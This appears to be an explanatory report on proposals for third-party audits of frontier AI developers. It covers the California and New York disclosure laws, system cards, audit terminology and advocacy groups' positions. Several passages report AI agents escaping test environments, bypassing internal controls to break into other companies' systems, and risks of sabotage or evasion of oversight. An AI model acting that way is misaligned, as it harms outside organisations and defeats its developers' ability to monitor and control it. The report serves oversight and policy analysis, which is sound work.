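# Proposals for Independent Audits and Pre-Deployment Risk Assessments of Frontier AI Models

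## Frontier models, the safety documents developers publish, and the kinds of outside check

In an audit of frontier AI, a qualified outsider examines a company that trains one of the world's most capable AI models and states whether its safety claims are true or whether its practices meet some standard. A pre-deployment risk assessment estimates, before the company releases a model or deploys it widely among its own staff, how much harm the model could cause and how far safeguards reduce that harm. The company can write this assessment itself. Proposals for outside audits and assessments start from the complaint that the public learns about the dangers of these models mainly from the businesses that sell them.

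### Frontier models and the companies that build them

A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models of its time. The same model can write software, answer a medical question and plan an experiment, unlike narrow tools such as software that sorts job applications for employers. Lawmakers need a threshold that companies can check for themselves, and California and New York based theirs on computing power. Under California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53), a model counts as frontier if its training took more than 10^26 arithmetic operations, or a hundred trillion trillion. AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), an archived copy of the Act, shows that the count includes the original training run and later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward).

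Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, a long proposal led from the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI), prefer to define the frontier by what models can do. Their definition covers any general-purpose model or system no more than a year behind the best on a broad set of benchmarks. They concede that a computing-power threshold is easier to administer and more predictable for companies, but worry that it measures an input. The computing power a model uses to answer a question has come to matter more, and the statutory count leaves it out. The drawback of a capability definition is that the number of models it covers would swing with the pace of progress. California requires its Department of Technology to advise by January 1, 2027, and every year after that, on whether to change the state's definition.

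The company that trains a frontier model is its developer. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft, Amazon and xAI all have safety policies. A growing number of frontier systems come from China, though Brundage and colleagues knew of no outside testing of Chinese systems before release. SB 53 puts its heavier duties on "large frontier developers", those that had annual revenue above $500 million, counting affiliates. Some developers publish a model's weights, the numbers that training adjusts, so anyone can download and run the model. The AVERI-led proposal mostly sets open-weight models aside because checking them raises different access problems.

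### System cards, safety frameworks and transparency reports

A developer usually publishes a system card, or model card, with a new model, describing its abilities, the tests used to assess them and its safeguards. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 came out on September 1 and covers one model in two configurations. Fable is generally available and has additional safeguards that stop it from performing certain tasks in biology and cybersecurity. According to *Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1*, a review on the forum LessWrong, the configurations differ in their classifiers, which are filters applied to the same underlying model. The card is more than 200 pages long and covers subjects including safety, alignment (how far the model's behaviour matches what its developer intends) and the model's welfare.

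The conclusions in a system card are the developer's own. Anthropic's July *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 relies on an earlier finding that Claude Fable 5 posed very low alignment risk, and adds that Opus 5 shows no new concerning alignment properties. That conclusion may well be right, but it and the earlier finding are both Anthropic's assessments of its own products.

A safety framework is a developer's standing, company-wide policy for assessing and limiting severe risks from whatever it builds. Anthropic's is its Responsible Scaling Policy. The framework commits the developer in advance to looking for certain dangers, and a system card describes what it found. Anthropic's June *System Card* (2026) for Claude Sonnet 5 reports that the company tested the model's overall level of risk in several areas outlined in the policy, and concluded that Sonnet 5 posed very low alignment risk,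 though more than earlier Sonnet models. Anthropic also issues periodic risk reports, including one from August 2026.

SB 53 requires a transparency report for each new or substantially modified frontier model, and New York's law will do the same. A system card that contains the required items satisfies this duty, so developers don't need to publish a separate document. Anthropic published the Fable 5.1 card eight months after SB 53 took effect, and the card can serve as the transparency report for that model if it contains those items.

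### What California and New York make developers publish

According to Davis Wright Tremaine's *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law* (2025), Governor Newsom signed California's SB 53 on September 29, 2025. The law took effect on January 1, 2026. *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* reports that New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act was signed on December 19, 2025, and a negotiated rewrite on March 27, 2026. The act takes effect on January 1, 2027.

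The rewrite brought New York's Act very close to California's. Both Acts deal with catastrophic risk, which they define as a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; a cyberattack or a serious crime such as murder or theft that the model commits without meaningful human oversight; or the model's escape from the control of its developer or user.

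A large frontier developer must publish a safety framework that covers ten subjects. Several concern the model, including the thresholds at which its capabilities could pose a catastrophic risk, the mitigations that follow, and the review of both before the developer deploys the model or uses it extensively in-house. Others concern the company, including how it protects unreleased weights, responds to incidents, governs itself internally and uses outside standards. One concerns the risk that a model used in-house might evade its users' oversight. The developer must review the framework every year and, within 30 days of making a material change, publish the new version with a justification.

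Every frontier developer must publish a transparency report by the day it deploys a frontier model. The report must give the developer's website, a way to contact it, the model's release date, the languages and kinds of output the model supports, its intended uses and any general restrictions on its use. Large developers must also summarize their catastrophic risk assessments, the results, the extent to which third-party evaluators took part, and the other steps they took under the framework. Both Acts allow redactions for trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety and national security. The developer must describe and justify each redaction as far as those concerns permit, and keep the full text for five years.

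The differences are mostly in enforcement.

| | SB 53 (California) | RAISE Act (New York) |
|---|---|---|
| In force | January 1, 2026 | January 1, 2027 |
| Safety framework | Describes how the developer "approaches" the ten subjects | Describes "in detail" how it "handles" the same ten |
| Critical safety incidents | Report to the state within 15 days | Report to the state within 72 hours |
| Maximum civil penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million for the first violation, $3 million for each later one |
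| Responsible office | Office of Emergency Services | A new office in the Department of Financial Services |

The California penalty comes from Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California*, and the New York entries from the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*. Both states also require large developers to send them regular summaries of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use of their models, and both laws exempt those summaries from public-records requests.

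A large developer must publish a framework and comply with it, but the developer writes that framework itself. Both Acts also prohibit developers from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, unless the statement was reasonable and made in good faith. The Acts mention third parties only in their disclosure requirements. The framework must describe how the developer uses them, and the transparency report must summarise how far they took part. Under that wording, a developer could report that no third party took part. Earlier versions of both bills went further, and an analysis for the California State Assembly describes a yearly third-party audit that would have begun in 2030.

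New York may get outside reviewers by another route. The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* reports that the state has set up a research centre at Binghamton University, which will evaluate advanced AI systems and help the new office review the frameworks companies submit. The same article notes that an Illinois law, also due to take effect at the start of 2027, adds independent compliance audits to similar duties.

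### Evaluation, verification, assessment, audit and certification

In *Assessing AI*, a survey for the Center for Democracy & Technology, Bogen (2025) writes that people debating outside checks sometimes use auditing, impact assessment, red-teaming, evaluation and assurance as synonyms and sometimes as quite distinct terms, and warns that this confusion leaves people expecting different things from the same exercise. The AVERI-led scheme is the tidiest attempt to distinguish these terms.

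Evaluation is any work that measures or analyses the properties of a model, a system or the organisation that runs it, such as testing how well a model writes malicious code. Verification is narrower and checks whether a specific claim, commitment or property is true, such as whether a developer used as much computing power as it reported. Assessment covers work that does either or both, however casual or thorough. Brundage and colleagues observe that outsiders so far do little verification, partly because developers make few claims precise enough to confirm or refute.

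An audit is an assessment in which a qualified party systematically examines an organisation's activities, records, technologies and claims, to assure others that the organisation's information is accurate or that it meets applicable standards. For *frontier AI auditing*, the scheme also requires the auditor to be a third party with deep and secure access to non-public information. The audit must end in a report that outsiders can rely on, setting out the audit's scope, conclusions and reasoning, though the developer's board may see a fuller version.

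Certification, a formal statement that a product or organisation has met a standard, may come afterwards. AI is difficult to certify because developers keep changing their systems, sometimes within days. Brundage and colleagues therefore propose "live certification", under which a certificate is valid only while the assumptions behind it hold, and is downgraded or sent back for review after a material change.

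All of this work can be first-party or third-party, except frontier AI auditing, which is by definition third-party. First-party work is the developer's own and makes up most of a system card. Third-party work comes from someone outside the developer and independent of it. In practice, independence is a matter of degree, and Bogen suggests asking who decides which systems the assessor examines, what questions the assessor may ask, and whether the findings are made public. A developer has plenty of access to its own models but little credibility in judging them, while most outsiders have more credibility but little access.

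Buck, who writes for the AI safety nonprofit Redwood Research, instead separates generating facts from analysing evidence. Attacking a model to see whether its safeguards hold generates a fact, while reading a developer's whole case for releasing the model and judging whether the conclusion follows is analysing evidence. Buck thinks the two call for very different skills, doubts that one organisation should do both, and names *Frontier AI Auditing* among the papers that conflate them. The criticism has some merit, since *Frontier AI Auditing* uses the word "evaluation" for both jobs. The distinction matters to anyone hiring an auditor, because a team that is excellent at breaking safeguards may be poor at weighing an argument.

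### Four cases

Suppose a university group runs a benchmark, a fixed set of scored questions, on a new model through the interface that any customer uses. This is third-party evaluation, and judged by Bogen's questions it is very independent, because the developer controls neither the test nor the resulting paper. If the group repeats a test from the system card, it is also verifying one claim. It is not auditing, because it sees only the model's answers and none of the company's records, safeguards or decisions. It may not even know exactly what it tested, because providers sometimes switch to a weaker version of a model without announcing it when their servers are overloaded.

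In the second case, a developer hires specialists to red-team a model before release, which means attacking it to draw out harmful behaviour, and has them sign a non-disclosure agreement. They may get a version with weaker safeguards, so their access is far better than the university's. But the developer can use the contract to shape the scope and timing of the work, and can decide whether anything is published. The purpose may also be vague. Bogen points out that some red-teaming looks for harms nobody foresaw, which calls for a wide range of testers with few restrictions, while some checks whether a particular safeguard is adequate, which calls for specialists and a fixed protocol. Both kinds are evaluations for the client's benefit. The same attack could form part of an audit if it tested a stated claim, such as that a filter blocks a certain class of request, and the testers could publish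 their conclusion whatever it was.

Government testing before release comes closer to an audit, but it is still evaluation, of an unusually well-informed kind. The UK AI Security Institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation have tested OpenAI and Anthropic models before launch, and Brundage and colleagues credit them with finding safety problems that the developers then fixed. Both bodies are outside the industry, and in some pilots they have seen internal documents and the model's chain of thought, the intermediate reasoning it writes before an answer. The British institute has over 100 technical staff and £66 million a year. But the testers look mainly at what the model can do and seldom at how the company runs itself. Developers take part voluntarily, and governments publish little about the results. The testers also do not state whether the developer's claims are true or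 whether it has met a standard, as an audit would.

For the AI Safety Index, the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on the risks of advanced technology, has experts grade the main developers on their safety practices, largely from public documents. As an audit should, the index covers whole companies, applies criteria and publishes a conclusion. In Buck's classification it is evidence analysis, whereas the other three cases generate facts. But it lacks the access needed for a structured examination of a company's records. The experts may know things that are not public, and Brundage and colleagues accept that this probably influences their grades, but such knowledge is no substitute for that access. A grade built on public documents also mixes up how safe a company is with how much it discloses. Buck cites a similar scorecard, AI Lab Watch, which at first marked Google down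 on security because the company disclosed little about it. Some Google DeepMind staff then found the scorecard less credible.

None of the four is an audit as the AVERI-led scheme defines the term, and the scheme describes full audits as not yet existing. It does count a review by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates models, among the first audits at the lowest of its four AI Assurance Levels. METR reviewed Anthropic's report on the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4 and 4.1, examining the company's methods, its test results, and its descriptions of how it deployed and safeguarded the models. Buck classifies the review as evidence analysis. The clearest early example of a frontier audit therefore consisted mostly of reading, although many people who call for outside checks have testing in mind.

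### Why the question became urgent in 2026

In 2026, AI agents, which are systems that carry out long tasks with little supervision, broke into outside computer systems during tests. NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* reports that Anthropic and OpenAI both said they would work more with third-party evaluators after a series of incidents in which AI systems acted improperly or in ways their developers did not expect. In mid-September, Anthropic announced that the consulting firm Accenture would place evaluators inside the company with access similar to employees', the first arrangement of its kind. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said he was interested in something similar. On September 29, executives of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, SpaceXAI (the successor to xAI) and Nvidia signed a White House document of voluntary commitments, including a promise to work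 with "an independent external auditor or evaluator" on their safety practices. Because the promise allows for either an auditor or an evaluator, a company could keep it with an evaluation that checks no particular claim and ends in no public conclusion.

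## What an audit adds to published model documentation

California and New York rely mainly on developers publishing documents about their models. If those documents are poor, the obvious remedy is to demand better ones. Advocates of audits therefore have to show that a reader couldn't judge a model's safety even from a good system card. Brundage and colleagues argue this at length, and their argument has four premises.

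1. Some facts needed to judge safety are legitimately confidential.
2. Developers have a commercial interest in favourable findings.
3. Outsiders with only public access can't check most of what developers claim.
4. A qualified auditor with deeper access can.

### What developers publish now

The broadest measurement of disclosure is the Foundation Model Transparency Index, in which academic researchers score AI companies each year on 100 indicators. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) gave 13 companies an average of 41 out of 100, compared with 58 in 2024 and 37 in 2023. Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) lists IBM at 95, DeepSeek at 32, Alibaba at 26, and xAI and Midjourney at 14 each. Among companies scored in both 2024 and 2025, Meta lost 29 points, OpenAI 14, Google 6 and Anthropic 5. The Brazilian magazine Exame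 still reported these results as current in October 2026.

The 17-point fall is weak evidence that developers became more secretive. The researchers kept only 9 of the 100 indicators unchanged, deliberately made several harder to satisfy, and scored a different set of companies. Many indicators also cover topics such as energy use and data workers' pay, which have little to do with catastrophic risk, so the counts for the safety items are more useful here.

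| What the company discloses | Companies, out of 13 |
|---|---|
| Results of capability tests | 12 |
| Measures against theft of model weights | 8 |
| Thresholds at which risk becomes unacceptable | 7 |
| Names of outside parties hired to evaluate risk | 5 |
| Risk tests done before release and reported at release | 4 |
| Tests of whether its mitigations work | 3 |
| Code and prompts for repeating its risk tests | 1 |
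| Code and prompts for repeating its mitigation tests | 0 |
| Overlap between training data and test questions | 0 |

The scores cover models from around the first half of 2025, before any of the state laws took effect. Several of the 13 companies are far from the frontier. OpenAI and Anthropic are among the four that reported risk tests at release, but Google, Meta and xAI are not.

The civil-liberties nonprofit CDT, which also published Bogen's survey, had already complained about Google's record in its comments on a March 2025 draft report by California's working group on frontier models. CDT cited press reports that Google had broken a 2023 promise to publish a report with every significant new public model and was releasing Gemini models faster than their safety reports.

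On March 5, 2026, OpenAI released GPT-5.4 Thinking and the more expensive GPT-5.4 Pro, with a system card that covered only Thinking. Mahajan and a colleague (2026) complained in *the current sota model was released without safety evals* that what was probably the world's best system for some dangerous tasks had come out with no public safety tests, and that the same had happened with GPT-5.2 Pro three months earlier. Readers then pointed out that Pro is probably the same model given more computing power for each answer, and the post now carries a correction. For an earlier Pro version, OpenAI had argued that the ordinary model's test results were strong proxies, but it had also rerun the biology tests on Pro because the ordinary model was already close to a danger threshold and extra computing power can raise scores. Nobody outside the company could tell whether it had rerun those tests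 for GPT-5.4 Pro.

*OpenAI may have violated California’s AI safety law with latest model releases* (Forlini, 2026) reports an allegation by the Midas Project, a watchdog group, that OpenAI committed to publishing risk assessments, including for loss of control, and hasn't done so. An outside group could make this allegation just by comparing OpenAI's commitments with its publications.

All of these are failures to publish, and a strict publication rule might fix them. The four premises concern what would be left over.

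### Confidential facts

Some secrecy is justified. Developers already withhold details of how someone might use a model to make a chemical or biological weapon, and a full account of a safeguard would help people break it. NTIA, the US telecommunications agency, warns in *AI System Access for Researchers and Other Third Parties* that giving outsiders access to system components can endanger trade secrets and controls against misuse. Bucknall, Trager and Osborne (2025) point out in *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation* that evaluators also need to keep some test questions private, because a high score would mean little if the developer had trained the model on them.

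However, developers withhold far more than safety requires. IBM's score of 95 shows that a company can disclose almost everything on the list and stay in business, although its flagship is a small model that cost about $10 million and presumably involves fewer dangerous secrets. The index's item on weight security is better evidence, because the case for secrecy should be strongest there. Eight companies satisfied it, including Anthropic and Google, which had cited security as a reason for not disclosing other things. Wan and colleagues think that disclosing this level of detail weakens security little, if at all, and they attribute much of the remaining secrecy to copyright lawsuits and competition.

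So the premise holds, but for fewer facts than developers now withhold. Readers can't tell a necessary redaction from a convenient one, but an auditor who has seen the full text can. Neely (2026), in *Safety claims are becoming legal claims (Anthropic and AP)*, describes such an arrangement, which Anthropic announced in October 2026 with the evaluator METR. Anthropic may require redactions only in categories fixed beforehand, and METR may say publicly whether it thinks the redactions were justified. Anthropic still decides what falls into each category.

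### The interest in favourable findings

A developer that finds a serious danger may have to delay a product, pay for new safeguards or explain itself to a regulator. Brundage and colleagues describe pressure on safety teams to narrow their tests or approve a model early to meet a launch date. Developers also have a reason to report selectively, because capability scores help to sell a model and evidence of risk can be used to sue them. The index offers some indirect evidence of this, since 12 of the 13 companies published capability results and only 4 published risk results at release.

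OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta do, however, publish bad news about their own models, some of it very serious. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) treats all three models in the family as "High" capability for both cyberattacks and biological and chemical risk, which brings extra safeguards. Anthropic reported that Sonnet 5 posed more alignment risk than its predecessors. In the summer of 2026, all three companies disclosed that research models had got out of their test environments and into other organisations' systems.

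Most of the conclusions in system cards may be correct despite developers' conflict of interest, but readers can't tell which ones are. An honest developer and a self-deceiving one could both report that risk is very low. Independent audits don't entirely remove this problem, since an auditor that depends on the developer for fees or access has a conflict of interest too.

### What outsiders can find out

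Outsiders can refute a claim about a public model much more easily than they can confirm it. If a developer reports that a filter stops requests for malicious code and a researcher gets malicious code, that counts against the claim. If the researcher fails, the filter may be good or the researcher may not have tried hard enough. Dangerous capabilities are hard to rule out for the same reason. A public model that refuses to help with a virus may lack the necessary knowledge, or its safeguards may be withholding it, and the researcher can't turn the safeguards off to find out.

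The companies can make testing even harder. Stanford HAI's *Safeguarding Third-Party AI Research*, a review of seven companies' policies, notes that researchers need accounts, which the companies can restrict, and that many companies block the kinds of requests that would expose safety problems.

Even so, outsiders have found out a good deal. CDT cites the research group Epoch AI, which tested OpenAI's o3-mini on a set of hard mathematics problems and got results substantially different from OpenAI's own. Mahajan and the same colleague noticed GPT-5.2 Pro's unusual strength on biology questions after running that model by mistake, at a cost of $6,000. Both cases favour the publication side of the argument, because the outsiders needed only a model they could use and a test they could run.

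Claims about what happens inside a company are harder for outsiders to check. Holz slightly overstates this in *Who checks what AI can do?*, writing that people outside the labs had no way to discover, reproduce or verify what had happened in the summer's escapes. CNA's *Do AI companies have to disclose dangerous incidents?* reports that outside researchers later identified further incidents, allegedly involving agents linked to OpenAI. Escapes leave traces on other people's computers, but a monitoring failure inside the company, or a test result that somebody decides not to write up, usually leaves none.

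In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that its agents had bypassed internal controls and broken into the infrastructure of the AI company Hugging Face. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that tests of the final model could never have caught this problem because it arose much earlier in development. Apollo, which evaluates models for covert misbehaviour and hopes to do embedded work itself, adds that many risks depend on procedures around the model, such as whether the company's monitors cover every place the model runs.

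### What access would let an auditor establish

Companies routinely show confidential material to financial auditors, prospective buyers and hired security testers, so there is precedent for giving trusted outsiders access. Government testing of models before release has already led to fixes. GovAI's *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* recommends starting with three things outsiders cannot see: how a developer monitors the AI agents its staff use, what permissions those agents have, and how well the models are aligned.

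But even with access, auditors lack an established science for interpreting test results. Alex Mallen of Redwood Research told NPR that it is hard to learn much from test results beyond the particular settings of the test. Anka Reuel, who studies AI evaluation at Stanford, said that results become less reliable as testing moves from a model to a system to several interacting agents. An auditor with access to repeat a developer's test may get the same result and still not know what it predicts.

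Outsiders also do not always get the access that the premise assumes. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) reports that external evaluators often have limited access to the model, limited information and little time. Some may also hold back what they know. The LessWrong post *Why AI Evaluation Regimes are bad* describes people at evaluation organisations who worry about losing access to models if they speak out. AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), an open letter with more than 100 signatories, asks that evaluators keep full editorial control and accept no payment that depends on what they find.

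An auditor can usually use records and interviews to check claims about what a company did, such as whether staff ran a test, which version of the model they tested and who objected to the result. Claims about what a model will do once millions of people use it are much harder to verify. An auditor can say whether the developer's evidence for them is as good as the field can manage, which is worth knowing but doesn't establish that the model is safe.

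### Five claims from a system card

How much a reader can check without an auditor varies by claim. The claims below are typical of a system card, and the middle column assumes a reader with technical skill and ordinary customer access.

| Claim | What a reader can check | What an auditor would examine |
|---|---|---|
| A dangerous capability is below the developer's threshold | Whether the card gives the threshold, the tests and the scores; whether the released model does better on any public test | Results with safeguards off; how hard the testers tried to draw the capability out; unpublished runs; overlap between training data and test questions |
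| A safeguard works | Whether known attacks get past it in the public product | Logs of attacks it missed; whether it covers every product and customer; results against attackers who know its design |
| The model weights are secure | The measures the developer describes; any breach that has become public | Who can reach the weights; access logs; reports from hired attackers; whether staff follow the written rules |
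| Outsiders tested the model | Whether the card names them; whether they confirm it and have published anything | The contract; the version, time and information they had; findings the card omits; what the developer changed afterwards |
| The release decision followed policy | Whether the card covers the steps in the published framework | Dates of tests and approvals; minutes; objections; any exception and who granted it |

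Readers of published model documentation can best check claims about safeguards, because thousands of people will attack a popular model in its first week and a small audit team is unlikely to match the variety of their attacks. Readers can also check claims about outside testing fairly well, provided the developer names the testers and leaves them free to talk. An auditor adds most on weight security and the release decision, where public evidence normally appears only after something has gone wrong.

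A reader can check only part of the capability claim from published documentation. OpenAI states that none of the three GPT-5.6 models reaches its "High" threshold for AI self-improvement. Stanford HAI's *Validating Claims About AI* suggests asking of any such statement what exactly is claimed, what the developer tested, and whether the test supports the claim. If the card is detailed enough, a competent reader can work through these questions without OpenAI's help. But the reader can't see whether the testers made a serious effort, or how much the models already speed up research inside the company. The second gap matters a great deal for this capability, because it would appear first in the developer's own laboratory.

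### Whether publication, penalties and whistleblowers could do the job

Critics can accept much of this and still object that audits are an expensive solution. Publishing tests in full lets anyone criticise them, including people no auditor would think of hiring. Penalties for false statements give executives a reason to be careful. Employees already know what happened inside the company, so if the law protected them when they spoke up, they could expose a broken promise without an outside team having to look for it.

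CDT wants developers to publish enough scientific detail about their tests for independent experts to repeat them, and considers a bare label such as "low" or "medium" risk of little use. *AI Transparency Starts With the Audience* (Allison-Hope and Wallace, 2026) proposes deciding first who needs the information and for which decisions, and making disclosures more consistent between companies. California can fine developers, and the Federal Trade Commission can pursue a company that misrepresents the safety of its products. Neely reports that eight state attorneys general have sued OpenAI, making the untested claim that its statements about ChatGPT's safety misled consumers. California's SB 53 also protects employees who work on critical safety risks when they report a serious danger from their employer's models.

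The objection is right about a large part of the problem. For claims about how a public model behaves, detailed publication is probably more worthwhile than an audit, and the index shows how much detail is still unpublished. It would be odd to audit companies that won't yet release the prompts they used.

A penalty for a false statement about what goes on inside a company works only if somebody discovers that the statement is false, which would be the auditor's job. California's fine is also small. Even for the smallest company that counts as a large developer, the $1 million maximum is about 0.2% of a year's sales. According to CNA, a company that sees alarming behaviour in testing may also have no clear duty to tell the public if there has been no data breach, harm to consumers or effect on investors.

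Whistleblowers can fill some of that gap, but they need to notice the problem, recognise it as serious and accept the risk to their careers. They are much better at exposing a scandal than at establishing that there isn't one. A hospital deciding whether to rely on a model wants to know that someone competent checked the safeguards and found them in order, which it can't infer from the absence of a leak.

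According to CDT, disclosure mandates may also conflict with the First Amendment, which restricts the government's power to compel speech. A law requiring developers to publish an auditor's summary might face the same problem, so this is at most a modest point in favour of audits. Nobody can yet say how much cheaper the alternatives to an audit are, because no one has carried out a full audit of the kind Brundage and colleagues propose. They accept that audits will always cost something, and that the cost rises with the confidence required.

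### What auditors need from the documents

Even a complete audit regime would depend on published documents. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) bases its whole design on verifying or falsifying developers' safety claims and publicly reporting the outcome. An auditor can hardly test a claim that has no definite content. OpenAI writes that the GPT-5.6 safeguards "sufficiently minimize the associated risks". To test this, an auditor would first have to get OpenAI to say which attackers it had in mind, how often they might succeed and how much harm would be tolerable. Getting those answers might be one of the more valuable results of the audit, since a developer that faces penalties for false statements has a strong incentive to keep its wording vague.

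The auditor's published summary also becomes part of the model's documentation. Under the October arrangement, METR will publish its own assessments of Anthropic, which Anthropic can't veto, and the biosecurity group SecureBio is reviewing a chapter of Anthropic's risk reports. Readers will then be able to compare Anthropic's account of a Claude model with a second one.

That account can go out of date, like a system card, because the developer keeps changing the system. CDT complains that system cards accompany big releases and miss the small updates that add up between them. An audit summary therefore has to identify the version it covers, what the auditor saw and what they took on trust. CDT uses the term "transparency-washing" for token disclosures that put no burden on a company. A good example would be a line in a system card stating only that independent experts have audited the model.

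## Which organisations have called for audits, and what became of their proposals

The demand for outside audits of frontier developers comes mostly from American nonprofits. They agree that a company shouldn't be the only judge of its own safety claims, but differ on which risks an audit should cover, whether the law should require one, and what should happen to a company that does badly. Since 2024, legislators have put audit clauses into bills in four states and in Congress. Illinois was the first state to enact one.

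### What the advocacy groups want

The think tank AVERI led the work on *Frontier AI Auditing*. Miles Brundage, who had led policy research at OpenAI, cofounded it in 2025 and launched it publicly in January 2026. According to Fortune's *Former OpenAI policy chief creates nonprofit institute* (2026), its founding idea is that AI companies shouldn't grade their own homework, a comparison used in most campaigns for audits. Brundage writes in *The Launch of AVERI* that the goal is to make third-party audits of frontier AI effective and universal.

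Brundage doesn't rely on legislation alone to bring about audits. Insurers could require an audit before covering a company that uses AI, and large customers could require one before buying. AVERI's list of risks is longer than that of most bills. According to TBPN Digest's *Miles Brundage launches AVERI, an independent AI auditing institute* (2026), it includes deliberate misuse, unintended behaviour, ordinary security weaknesses and wider harms to society.

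AVERI had raised $7.5 million by its launch, towards a target of $13 million that would pay for 14 staff for two years. AllMind's *Former OpenAI policy chief creates nonprofit institute* lists donors including Halcyon Futures, the grant-maker Coefficient Giving, the AI Underwriting Company and Fathom, another group that campaigns for outside checks. The Decoder reports that some of the money came from employees of AI companies. AVERI refuses cash from frontier developers but accepts free credits for using their models. The credits create much less dependence on developers than a grant would, but losing them would still affect an organisation that studies these models.

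Secure AI Project and Encode (formerly Encode Justice) work mainly on legislation. Both were official sponsors of California's SB 53, the state's term for outside groups that help promote a bill, and Encode had earlier backed SB 1047. In WIRED's *Illinois Lawmakers Just Passed America’s Strongest AI Safety Bill*, Scott Wisor, Secure AI Project's policy director, argued for the Illinois law by saying that someone independent should check whether the companies keep their safety commitments. This would be a compliance audit, which is narrower than what AVERI asks for.

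Fathom wants the government to license private verifiers that would compete for developers' business. Its chief executive, Andrew Freedman, thinks the technology moves too fast for lawmakers to write detailed safety rules that last. When Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced the FRONTIER Act in July 2026, Fathom (2026) welcomed it as the most complete federal plan for this kind of verification. Its main request was that the government be able to push a company to fix weaknesses a verifier finds, without waiting until a catastrophe is imminent. Fathom says that philanthropists fund it and that it takes no corporate donations, including from frontier developers.

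Daniel King, a research fellow at the Foundation for American Innovation, a right-leaning think tank, also supports the FRONTIER Act. The Act reserves its most demanding assessments for companies that exceed both a revenue and a spending threshold. King would apply them to companies that exceed either one, because a research venture could spend more than $10 billion before it sells anything. He also wants officials to be able to lower the computing-power threshold for a frontier model as well as raise it, in case developers learn to build equally capable models with less computation.

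The Federation of American Scientists (FAS) has focused on who pays evaluators. Caroline Siegel-Singh of FAS said in Jefferson Public Radio's *‘Evaluators’ are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure* that companies and governments should pool money for evaluators, so that developers don't pay their own evaluators directly. She also wants evaluators to share their work so that their peers can judge its quality.

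The Center for Democracy and Technology (CDT) supports outside assessment but is the least confident that it will work. Its *Proposals for Third-Party AI Assessment in 2026* (2026) accepts that outsiders can reduce conflicts of interest and bring in expertise that a company lacks, but notes that tests that measure what the assessor wants to know remain very hard to design. CDT's Miranda Bogen said in September that outside testers can't change companies' behaviour without other tools. According to Broadband Breakfast's *CDT's Miranda Bogen Presses for AI Audits That Can Change Company Behavior* (2026), CDT also warns that industry's proposals mostly target catastrophic risk and may miss harms to civil rights and liberties. Bogen's colleague Matt O'Shaughnessy told Jefferson Public Radio that organisations that undergo an assessment only because the law requires it often do the minimum.

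Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), another advocacy group, accepts the idea of private auditors but objects to the FRONTIER Act's terms. ARI's president, Brad Carson, argues in *FRONTIER Act Improves on Prior Proposal, but Requires Critical Changes* that the federal market for auditors would take years to develop, while the bill would override state laws immediately.

| Organisation | Risks covered | Required by law? | Who would audit | After a bad result |
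|---|---|---|---|---|
| AVERI | Misuse, unintended behaviour, security and social harms | Not necessarily; insurers and customers could also demand audits | Independent auditors with deep access | Customers, insurers and the public can act on the published conclusion |
| Secure AI Project | Catastrophic risk | Yes | A qualified auditor the developer hires | Under SB 315, publication, and state penalties for violations |
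| Encode | Catastrophic risk | Yes | A third-party auditor the developer hires | Under SB 1047, the attorney general could have sued over violations |
| Fathom | Catastrophic risk | Yes | Competing private verifiers with a government licence | The government presses the developer to fix weaknesses early |
| Foundation for American Innovation | Catastrophic risk | Yes | Licensed verifiers for the largest developers, other auditors for the rest | The Commerce Department can suspend a model if catastrophe is imminent |
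| ARI | Catastrophic risk, without weakening state protections for patients and consumers | Yes | Private auditors, with state laws still in force | Congress should debate whether developers alone may decide to release a risky model |
| FAS | Advanced AI in general | Not its main concern | Evaluators paid from a common fund | Evaluators share results so that others can check them |
| CDT | Catastrophic risk, and harms to civil rights and liberties | Wary of minimal compliance | Teams with a wide range of expertise | Regulators need other tools to change what the company does |

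The groups that have worked most closely on bills mostly limit their proposals to catastrophic risk. They can use the definition in the California and New York laws, which legislators have already accepted and which avoids most disputes about bias, speech and consumer protection. But as CDT points out, a company could then pass every audit while its models discriminate.

The last column is the least developed. None of these groups would require a model to pass an audit before release, although ARI comes close by questioning whether developers should make the release decision alone. Most of the groups seem to expect a bad audit result to influence developers indirectly, through publicity, lawsuits or the threat of government action.

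### The audit clauses that failed

State Senator Scott Wiener introduced SB 1047 in California in February 2024. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 1047* records a proposal to add third-party audits from 2028. The version that passed in August moved the date up to January 1, 2026. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024) would have required developers to hire an auditor every year and show the full report to the attorney general on request.

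Under SB 1047, the auditor would have checked compliance with the bill's own duties, including a ban on releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, such as mass casualties from a biological weapon. On its face, this would have required the auditor to judge whether a risk was unreasonable as well as whether staff had followed a procedure. The bill made the procedural check easier by requiring developers to write their safety protocols objectively and in enough detail for a third party to tell readily whether they had followed them.

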